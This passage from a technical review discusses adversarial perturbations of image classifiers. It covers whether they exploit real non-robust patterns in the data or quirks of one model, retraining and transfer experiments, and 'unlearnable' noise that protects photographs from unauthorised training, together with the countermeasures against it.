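average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ within the budget:

average of [ the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful, non-robust feature clearly meets the first condition, but an attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

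For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the two quantities differ by a simple penalty:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · sensitivity

Here sensitivity is how far the rescaled feature can move for each unit of budget.

Suppose an input consists of 10,001 numbers. The first is the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of the others is 0.01 times the label, plus independent noise with the same standard deviation. Take the first number as one feature and the sum of the other 10,000 as another. In the first number, the label contributes 1 and the noise about 0.5. In the sum, the label contributes 100 and the noise about 50, so the two features are equally informative. But if an attacker can change every number by 0.02, the first number moves by 0.02 and the sum by 200.

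| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Right answers using this feature alone, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single strong number | 0.89 | 0.88 | 97.7% → 97.5% |
| Sum of 10,000 weak numbers | 0.89 | −0.89 | 97.7% → 2.3% |

The classifier that is most accurate on unaltered inputs gives both features equal weight. Its score is the single number plus a hundredth of the sum, and it gets 99.8% of unaltered inputs right but only 49% under attack. Ordinary training favours this classifier because it rewards only accuracy on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training favours a classifier that uses only the single number, which is about two points less accurate on unaltered inputs but keeps almost all of its accuracy under attack.

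Goh looked for real features of this kind by separating trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 with weighted sums of pixels. None of the basic patterns in the data stood out as both useful and fragile, but adding up many fragile, barely useful patterns produced such a feature, much like the sum in the example.

Goh also found a gap in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition, even though only its robust part is predictive. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show that a fragile pattern is itself informative.

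### Rebuilding images from what a robust model uses

If non-robust features in the training images make networks fragile, then removing those features should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a filter. The last layer before its class scores turns an image x into a list of numbers, g(x), and these are the features it uses to classify. For each training photograph x, the method has four steps:

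1. Pick another training photograph at random, whatever its class, as a starting point.
2. Compute g for both photographs.
3. Change the pixels of the starting photograph by gradient descent until its g is close to g(x).
4. Store the result with the label of x.

On CIFAR-10, the third step used 1,000 small gradient updates per image. The starting photograph is chosen at random, so its class is unrelated to the stored label. Any pattern that the robust model ignores should survive from that photograph, and therefore can't help a new network predict the label. This assumes that the gradient updates don't change the ignored patterns, which the method can't guarantee.

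The researchers then trained a new network on the rebuilt images without adversarial examples. As a control, they rebuilt the images with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs and the maximum Euclidean distance by which the attacker could change each one.

| Training images | Training | No attack | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
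| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with ordinary model | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with robust model | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Training on images rebuilt with the robust model raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4% to 48%. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps and trying a different attack loss made little difference, so an ineffective attack doesn't explain the result. The control shows that the rebuilding process alone doesn't produce robustness. Network design and ordinary training can't be the whole cause of fragility, since the same design and training gave a much less fragile network when the images changed.

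The new network was still far less robust than one with adversarial training, partly because rebuilt images differ from real photographs. Under the weaker attack, a network trained on rebuilt images scored 77% on those images, 62% on rebuilt test images and 48% on ordinary test photographs.

One objection is that the rebuilt images merely pass on the behaviour of the robust model used to make them. Ilyas and colleagues agree that the method resembles distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They got the same results when the new network had a different architecture, so the images don't just encode the first model's weights. But the experiment can't show whether the patterns that the filter removed helped models recognise real photographs.

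### Relabelling images after a small perturbation

To test whether the fragile patterns are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which those patterns were the main guide to the right answer:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Choose a wrong target class for a photograph, such as "deer" for a cat.
3. Use 100 steps of PGD to push the photograph towards "deer" according to that network.
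4. Store the altered photograph with the label "deer", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored images and labels.
6. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the perturbation could move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, shifts each value by about two of 255 brightness steps. A person would still see a cat in the stored picture and consider its label wrong.

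The researchers chose the target classes in two ways. In random relabelling, they picked each photograph's target at random, so it was occasionally the true class. In systematic relabelling, the target was the next class on the list, so all cats became deer. They also used a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and changed each photograph by a distance of up to 3.

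| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, randomly relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, systematically relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes in the subset are breeds of dog. If the test photographs follow the same proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, close to the 64.4% in the table. The relabelled training sets don't favour that answer, though, because random relabelling makes every label about equally common and systematic relabelling gives the dogs another class's label. The results are still impressive, but they depend heavily on how well the network recognises dogs.

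Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that at least some of the perturbations must contain patterns that also distinguish real deer from real cats, because the new network does much better than guessing on ordinary photographs. If the original network were merely oversensitive to some pattern that predicts nothing about real photographs, the perturbations would have filled the stored images with that pattern, and the new network would have learned it and failed on ordinary photographs.

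### Why systematic relabelling is the stricter test

With random relabelling, the perturbations could still carry a small amount of ordinary, visible evidence. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by only 0.1. When the labels are random, the feature agrees with them as often as it disagrees, so its average agreement is 0. Perturbing each image moves the feature 0.1 towards the assigned label, which raises the average agreement to 0.1. A new network could learn from this small agreement and recognise real cats without using any non-robust feature.

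Systematic relabelling rules out this explanation. When every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average agreement starts at −1, and the perturbation raises it only to −0.9. A network that learned this visible feature would call real cats dogs, which would lower its score on ordinary photographs. It can therefore do well only by using patterns that the perturbation reversed.

The same reasoning applies to Goh's mixed features. The perturbation would reverse only their useless part, while the robust part would still lead the model to learn the wrong class.

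Ilyas and colleagues also found that the new network relied more on the faint patterns than on what people see in the pictures. They relabelled the CIFAR-10 training images systematically, so that every cat, for example, had the label "deer". A network that relied mainly on what people see would tend to label an ordinary photograph of a cat "deer" too. The new network gave ordinary test photographs their true class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class 16.2% of the time.

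When a robust model supplied the perturbations, these proportions reversed. The new network chose the true class 5.8% of the time and the shifted class 65.5%, as expected if small changes can't reverse the features that a robust model uses. With random relabelling, perturbations from the robust model gave 25.2% accuracy, which is better than guessing, presumably because of the leak of visible evidence.

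### Repeating the result

Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first. Each wrote new code for the relabelling experiment and got the experiment to work. Goh found that leaked visible evidence contributed a little to the result when the labels were random, but found no sign of it when they were systematic.

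*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) repeated the experiment with a WideResNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77.1% with random relabelling and 42.8% with systematic relabelling. The systematic figure is almost the same as in the original experiment. Perturbations that altered only a few pixels gave 54.9% with random relabelling, but just 16.8% with systematic relabelling.

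They also added perturbations to random noise instead of photographs, which leaves no background or other real content for the new network to learn from. A network trained on this noise recognised about 30% of ordinary handwritten digits, three times as many as it would by guessing. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy stayed at about 10%, so a perturbation alone doesn't always teach a new network what a class looks like. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike natural photographs for a network to learn anything from it that carries over to them.

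### How a perturbation can contain the training data

A linear classifier shows how a faint pattern on one photograph can hold information about thousands of others. Each training step adds a small multiple of the images labelled +1 to the weights and subtracts a small multiple of those labelled −1. If the weights start at zero, they end up as a weighted sum of the training images. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels equals these weights, so a perturbation along the gradient is a faint blend of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted.

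Kumano and colleagues proved that something similar holds for networks with one hidden layer, provided the training images are nearly at right angles to one another. Real photographs seldom meet this condition. In a later paper, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped it by assuming a very wide network instead. For the simplest loss function, the perturbation of an image x points along:

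the sum over training images xₖ of yₖ · Φ(x, xₖ) · xₖ, plus a remainder

The factor Φ is always positive and gives more weight to training images that resemble x. The remainder matters less as images get larger and training gets longer. They also proved that a network trained only on perturbations makes the same predictions as the original network for inputs far enough from the decision boundaries, provided a few other conditions hold.

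These proofs cover two classes and networks much shallower than a ResNet-50. They also deal only with patterns in the raw pixels, while deep networks respond to more complex combinations. The theory therefore explains how perturbations can contain class information, but not how much of it a deep network's perturbations contain.

### A model with two bell curves

Ilyas and colleagues studied the link between fragility and data in a setting simple enough for exact proofs. Each class is a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, and the two classes have opposite means, +μ and −μ, but the same spread, Σ. The best classifier weights the inputs by Σ⁻¹μ, so it can give a large weight to a direction in which the data vary little. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 1 in one direction and both 0.1 in another. The two directions are equally informative, but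 their weights are 1 and 10, so a step of 0.1 changes the score by 0.1 in the wide direction and by 1 in the narrow one. An attacker who can move an input only a limited Euclidean distance will mostly move it along the narrow direction, which acts as a non-robust feature. The researchers proved that, for a fixed total variance, the attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. In their analysis, adversarial training still recovers the true means but overestimates the spread in the narrow directions, which lowers their weights. It also tends to align the gradient better with the line between the two class means, which offers a second explanation for why a robust model's perturbations look meaningful to people.

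### Why perturbations would transfer

According to this account, networks trained on the same kinds of photographs learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation made with one network can fool another by changing those patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on systematically relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on ordinary test photographs after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The relationship also held when they counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the chosen wrong class.

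Five architectures is a small sample, but shared patterns would produce this relationship. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed attacks that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. This result also fits the proposed link between transfer and learnable patterns, though it means that some perturbations don't rely on such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of fragility.

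### What the account predicts for helpful perturbations

The relabelling experiment essentially uses helpful perturbations, since the same calculation can push an image of either a cat or a deer towards "deer". If the patterns it adds to the cat image are evidence for deer in general, it should add similar evidence to the deer image.

In the earlier example with 10,001 numbers, the most accurate classifier's score averages 2 for an input labelled +1. The best helpful change raises that average to 4.02, and 2.00 of the 2.02 increase comes through the sum of weak numbers. A helper, like an attacker, therefore has the largest effect with a small change by altering non-robust features, which leads to three predictions.

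A helpful perturbation should add evidence that is associated with the class in the data, not only in the network that produced it. A new network trained on such perturbations should therefore learn to recognise ordinary photographs. This can't be true of every helpful perturbation, because those of Tao and colleagues worked even on a network with random weights, which had learned no patterns from photographs. A new network should learn little or nothing from relabelled images made with such a network, so these images would be a useful control. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit the blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful even in trained networks.

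Helpful perturbations made with an ordinary network should also mean little to people, as they did in the animal test by Talbot and colleagues. But this only weakly supports the account, since perturbations that exploited a quirk of a single network would mean just as little to people.

The prediction about transfer distinguishes the two explanations better. If helpful perturbations strengthen patterns in the data, they should help other networks trained on that data, especially architectures that learn well from the relabelled images, but they should do little for other networks if they exploit quirks of one. The printed borders for traffic signs made recognition worse when a different network classified the signs, while the patches of Si and colleagues helped detectors that had not been used to make them. Neither result is a clean test, because borders and patches hide part of the picture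 and can use any colours. A better test would use one network to make small changes to whole photographs, then check whether a second network classifies the changed photographs more accurately than the originals.

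## Do helpful perturbations use real patterns in the data or quirks of one model?

A perturbation can change a network's answer by altering a faint pattern that helps to tell deer from cats, or by exploiting a sensitivity that one network happened to pick up in training and that has nothing to do with deer. On the data view, perturbations mostly work in the first way, and on the model view they mostly work in the second. The difference matters for helpful perturbations because a pattern on a road sign or a raincoat is useful only if other companies' models respond to it too. Most of the evidence comes from attacks, which use the same calculation as helpful perturbations.

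### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran showed that quirks exist by building attacks out of little else. The experiment used one ResNet-18 as the target, f, and ten more that differed from it only in their random starting weights. An ordinary targeted attack lowers f's loss for a chosen wrong class. Nakkiran added a second term:

choose δ to minimise L(f(x + δ), wrong class) + the average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ(x + δ), true class)

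The second term penalises any change that also misleads the other ten networks, so the resulting change should be specific to f. Nakkiran then tried the attacks on newly trained networks. He also used them in the systematic relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, where cats are labelled "deer". The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Retrained network gives true class | Retrained network gives shifted class |
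|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Specific to f | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last two columns refer to ordinary test photographs. The network trained on the model-specific attacks learned only to attach the wrong names to what the pictures show. Yet those attacks fooled f almost as often as ordinary ones did. A perturbation's success on the model that produced it therefore can't show whether it uses real patterns in the data or quirks of that model. The same applies to the 100% scores for photographs with helpful perturbations.

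Engstrom and colleagues replied that this strengthens the link between transfer and learnable patterns, which seems right. But the ordinary PGD row supports the data view less strongly than their own experiment does. The retrained network chose the true class more often than the shifted one in their experiment, but chose the shifted class more often in the PGD row. So how much a network prefers the faint patterns depends on how the attacker makes them.

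Nakkiran also gave an example of how quirks arise. A model had to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple rule can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, wrong labels included, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

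### Two other explanations for the relabelling result

Visible evidence that leaks into the perturbations could account for part of the relabelling result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this leak by training a new linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, and small changes to the image can't alter it much.

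With random labels, the linear model classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, against 10% for guessing. With systematic labels it scored 6.81%, so the visible evidence was misleading, as intended. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the result for the ImageNet subset. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leak accounts for a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison implies. The 23.5% is also a minimum, since a deep network could extract more visible evidence than a linear model.

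Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered a different explanation that doesn't depend on perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the training photographs, and discarded those it labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels, classified 49.7% of test photographs correctly. He also used a network trained to read handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels read digits with 91% accuracy.

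Wallace concluded that the labels transfer what the first network has learned, which is a form of distillation, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that something is transferred, but argued that it must be useful patterns. For example, a half-trained network may label a picture of a horse on grass as a frog because the background is green. A new network that learns from this label to associate green with frogs will do better than chance on real frogs.

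Their best argument is Nakkiran's result. The labels on his model-specific images also match the first network's answers, but a new network learned nothing useful from those images, so matching labels are not enough to teach a new network.

### Fragile parts of visible patterns

The data view doesn't explain what the fragile patterns are. They could be accidents of data collection, unrelated to anything a person would call a deer. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many are small pieces of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of a dog. They call the fragile and visible features entangled.

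To test this, they trained a network on images relabelled so that it could rely only on fragile patterns. They then tested it on photographs rebuilt from a robust model's features, in which only the patterns the robust model uses should predict the class. If fragile patterns were separate from visible ones, the network should do no better than chance.

With random labels, the network scored 21% to 23% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, but leaked visible evidence could explain much of that. It scored 11% to 14% with systematic labels, only slightly better than guessing. This second result is a minimum, because visible patterns push a network trained with systematic labels towards the wrong answer, but it is weak evidence on its own.

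*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, a later paper, also supports this idea. It reports that a network trained on rebuilt CIFAR-10 images kept 42.2% accuracy when an attacker could change pixel values by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. A network with adversarial training kept 61.6% at 8/255. Most of the attacks that succeeded at 8/255 also affected other networks trained on the same rebuilt images, which suggests that the networks had again learned fragile patterns from images meant to contain only robust ones. This is easier to understand if visible patterns are partly built from fragile ones.

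Entanglement could also explain why perturbations that use real patterns in the data might transfer poorly between models. A dog has many small parts, and two networks may each learn to rely on a different set of them. Strengthening the nose texture would then add real evidence of a dog but do little for a network that relies on fur.

### Patterns that suit only one kind of training

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* accepts that fragile patterns predict labels but argues that this is not enough to make them real features, because a truly useful pattern should also help networks that learn without labels. The experiment covered three such methods: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one picture; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden parts of a picture; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

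The researchers trained each network on images rebuilt to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then fitted a linear classifier to what the network had learned, and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached after training on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all the training methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones, although non-robust features reached 0.645 with ordinary labelled training.

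Attacks also transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways.

This is good evidence that fragile patterns are less general than visible ones, but it doesn't show that they are absent from the data. Training without labels doesn't reward a network for keeping a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting labels. The non-robust images also look like noise, so a network that learns to reconstruct them may mostly learn details unrelated to the class. Whether or not fragile patterns are in the data, a helpful pattern designed for one model may not help a model trained by another method.

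### How many attacks depend on one model's weights

If both kinds of perturbation exist, the next step is to count them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* does this with four extra networks, identical to the attacked one except for their random starting weights. Averaging the four sets of probabilities gives a group answer. The measure is:

score = (distance between the group's answers to the original and altered image) ÷ (typical distance between its answers to ordinary photographs of the two classes)

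The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' outputs about as much as swapping a cat for a deer would, while a score near 0 means that it changed little except the attacked network's output. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

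| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With the smallest budget, only about a third of attacks succeeded, and most of those exploited quirks. With a budget of 8/255, nearly every attack succeeded and almost none exploited quirks. Exploiting a quirk apparently takes a smaller change than altering a pattern that other networks share, and PGD uses the shared patterns when the budget is large enough.

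Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model towards weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. It removed many of the quirks without making the shared patterns harder to alter.

A retraining test supports the measure. Training on systematically relabelled ordinary attacks gave 33.4% accuracy on normal photographs, but only 7.8% when the attacks were designed, like Nakkiran's, not to change other networks' answers. After random cropping, rotation and colour changes, ordinary attacks still produced the target class 95.1% of the time, while the model-specific ones did so 3.9% of the time and usually reverted to the original class. This suggests that patches optimised under random rotation and scaling contain fewer model-specific quirks than perturbations fitted to one fixed picture.

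The 0.2% figure does not guarantee that the perturbations will transfer to other models. All five networks had the same design and training, so a sensitivity that every ResNet-50 acquires would count as a pattern in the data even if other designs lacked it. The cut-off of 0.10 is also a choice, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* describes the two kinds as ends of a continuous range.

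### How helpful noise can spoil training

A perturbation can lower the loss without containing any information about the class. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used such perturbations to stop companies from training on people's photographs without permission. The owner adds faint noise to a picture before posting it, and a network that later trains on the picture learns little from it.

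The method searches for the noise and a network's weights together:

choose the weights and every δ to minimise the average of L(f(x + δ), y)

The method alternates between training a network for a few steps on the noisy images and using the helpful version of PGD to make each image easier for that network. It stops when the network makes almost no mistakes. The noise then stays fixed, and someone else trains a new network from scratch on the noisy images.

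The new network fails because the noise is easier to learn than the content of the photographs. An image that a network already classifies with confidence has little influence on further training, so once the network can classify the training images by their noise, it learns little about what a bird looks like. It then performs poorly on ordinary test photographs, which don't contain the noise. Researchers call a pattern like this a shortcut.

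Huang and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 94.77% to 19.93%. The same noise, made with a ResNet-18, cut the accuracy of three other model designs from over 91% to between 19% and 29%.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, showed that the noise is so simple that a linear classifier trained on it alone matched every piece to its label. When trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs instead, the classifier could fit only 49.9% of them. They then generated random patterns, one cluster per class, without computing gradients. These patterns spoiled training about as well as the optimised noise, and took seconds to generate for ImageNet, compared with dozens of hours for earlier methods. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds on this by making the noise with only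 linear classifiers.

This kind of noise is neither a real pattern in the data nor a quirk of one model. Random clusters contain no information about real birds, and they don't exploit an existing network's weights, because the network they affect is trained on them later. They work on many network designs because most networks learn an easy pattern if the training data contains one. A good result across several networks is therefore evidence of real patterns only if none of those networks trained on the perturbation.

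Attack noise can also spoil training, in a different way. Nakkiran noted that this follows from the relabelling result. If every correctly labelled cat image is perturbed towards another class, a new network will learn that class's faint patterns as "cat". Huang and colleagues found that attack noise computed separately for each image hardly interfered with training. But Yu and colleagues describe later work in which it interfered strongly, so the earlier failure probably came from the particular settings.

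### Whether the protection lasts

Noise protects only the pictures that carry it. When Huang and colleagues treated 80% of the training set, the network still reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when trained on the untreated fifth alone. The treated pictures added little, as their owners would want, but a company training on the whole set would still get a good model. In a test with faces, the photographs of 50 people out of more than 10,000 carried the noise. The network recognised those 50 in 16% of new photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. A system that only judges whether two photographs show the same person still worked fairly well on them, because it had learned to compare faces from other people's photographs.

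A company can also try to remove the shortcut. In Huang and colleagues' tests, standard random changes to the training images raised accuracy to at most 58.51%, and adversarial training raised it to about 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded with noise that lowers the loss even after an attack on each image, so that models can't learn from the images through adversarial training either.

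*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) sorts more recent countermeasures into three groups: cleaning the images with simple steps such as JPEG compression, changing the training procedure, and using generative models to remove the noise. It also notes that most work assumes a network trained from scratch, and that few studies have examined pretrained networks that are only fine-tuned on the protected images. Many companies would fine-tune a pretrained network in this way.

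Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found that even a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes, undoes much of the protection from existing methods. Their own method hides a random band of detail at each step of the search, so that the noise has to be effective in the remaining bands alone, and they report that the resulting protection survives filtering. The contest is likely to continue, and it favours the company, because an owner can't change a picture after posting it and the company can keep its copy until a better filter is available.

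### Why help may fail to transfer

The printed borders for traffic signs made other networks less accurate, and the perturbations for face recognisers had almost no effect on a second recogniser. Both results count against a simple version of the view that helpful perturbations use real patterns in the data, because such perturbations should also help other models. But there are several other explanations.

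Borders do some of their harm by covering the edge of the picture. That can't explain the harm to the face recognisers, because the faint pixel changes used there didn't cover any of the picture.

A tight budget might make helpful perturbations rely more on quirks, as it does for attacks at 1/255, but the borders and face perturbations had looser budgets. The borders could use any colours, and the face perturbations were limited to 8/255, at which quirks had almost disappeared on CIFAR-10. The threshold could be different for faces, particularly with only three PGD steps.

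Differences in network design also affect transfer. If networks learn different parts of the same visible pattern, we would expect even perturbations that contain only real evidence to transfer weakly between them. The two face recognisers differed in design, and so did the sign classifiers in every pair.

A helpful perturbation also resembles a targeted attack, and targeted attacks transfer much less often than untargeted ones. But this lower transfer rate doesn't explain why a pattern would make a second network perform worse. To do that, the pattern has to hide something or push the second network towards another class.

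Finally, a perturbation may fail to transfer to another model because of the loss used to find it, rather than because it relies on quirks of the first model. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made targeted attacks with one ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on a VGG16. With the same budget and source network, 9.6% of attacks succeeded when the search used cross-entropy loss, and 40.0% succeeded when it directly raised the target class's score. The low success rate with cross-entropy was therefore largely due to the choice of loss.

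However, the patches for people and household objects helped three unseen detectors, and the fast method for protecting photographs made ten unseen robust models more accurate even without an attack. That method took its labels from a separate classifier, but the perturbation still had to convey them to the other models, and a quirk of one model could not have done that.

### Perturbations from slightly robust models

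The success with robust models fits a broader result about attacks. Springer and colleagues made targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using several versions of ResNet-50, each trained to resist changes of a different size. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The table shows how often a second network, trained in the ordinary way, classified the altered photographs as the chosen wrong class. Each column heading gives the size of change, in Euclidean distance, that the ResNet-50 was trained to resist.

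| Second network | Ordinary source | Slightly robust source (0.1) | More robust source (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The attacks were more effective in every case when the source model was slightly robust. The gain was proportionally largest for the vision transformer, which has a very different design, and for CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions. On the ordinary convolutional networks, the attacks became less effective again when the source model was more robust.

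Springer and colleagues explain this by the features that networks share. They altered one photograph until its internal features in the source network matched those of a second photograph, then checked whether the features also matched in another network. With VGG16 as the other network, the similarity was 0.333 for an ordinary source, 0.528 for the slightly robust one and 0.333 for a source trained to resist changes up to a distance of 5. Slight robustness seems to remove sensitivities that other networks don't share, but strong robustness seems to also stop the source from using fragile patterns that those networks rely on.

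This favours a modified version of the data view, in which ordinary perturbations mix patterns that models share with patterns specific to one model. It doesn't prove that the shared patterns are all fragile. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 16/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 24, hundreds of times further than the slightly robust network had learned to resist. Perturbations of roughly that size, made with robust models, can change what people see, so some of the extra transfer may come from evidence that people can see too.

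For a misread photograph, a helpful perturbation is a targeted attack whose target is the true class. A slightly robust source model should therefore offer the same advantage here, though Springer and colleagues tested only attacks. A road authority that wanted a border to work on cars whose recognition models it doesn't know would do well to use such a source model and optimise the border to raise the true class's score directly.

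### An experiment that could separate the views

Testing small changes to whole photographs on a second network would be more informative with three kinds of perturbation. One is an ordinary helpful perturbation. Another is specific to the source network f, and a version of Nakkiran's formula would produce it:

choose δ to minimise L(f(x + δ), y) + the average over i of D(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

Here D measures how much another network's output changes, so the perturbation helps network f without changing the other networks' outputs. The third kind of perturbation comes from a slightly robust network.

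The researcher would put each kind through two tests. In the transfer test, networks that weren't used to make the perturbations classify the photographs with and without them, including photographs those networks originally got wrong. In the retraining test, the researcher takes a perturbation computed to help a network recognise a deer, adds it to a photograph of a cat, labels the result "deer" and trains a new network on many such images. The perturbation needs to be moved to a different photograph because a network trained on perturbed deer photographs labelled "deer" could learn from the deer itself, or use the perturbation as a shortcut.

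| Test | If help comes from patterns in the data | If help comes from quirks of f |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Other networks become more accurate | Other networks hardly change |
| Retraining | New network recognises ordinary deer | New network does no better than guessing |

A perturbation may lose its effect when it is added to a different picture, so a failure in the retraining test would not by itself show that the perturbation relied on a quirk of one model. Relabelled attacks computed on the cat photographs would show how well a new network can do under the same conditions, and the model-specific perturbations would show what result to expect from quirks alone.

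Nakkiran ran both tests on attacks in 2019, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* ran the retraining part in 2026. For helpful perturbations, the results described above cover only parts of the transfer test. The protected photographs come closest, but both the source network and the networks that benefited were robust. Repeating that comparison with ordinary networks as both the source and the recipients, and with the model-specific version as a control, would show how much of the usual helpful perturbation other networks can use.
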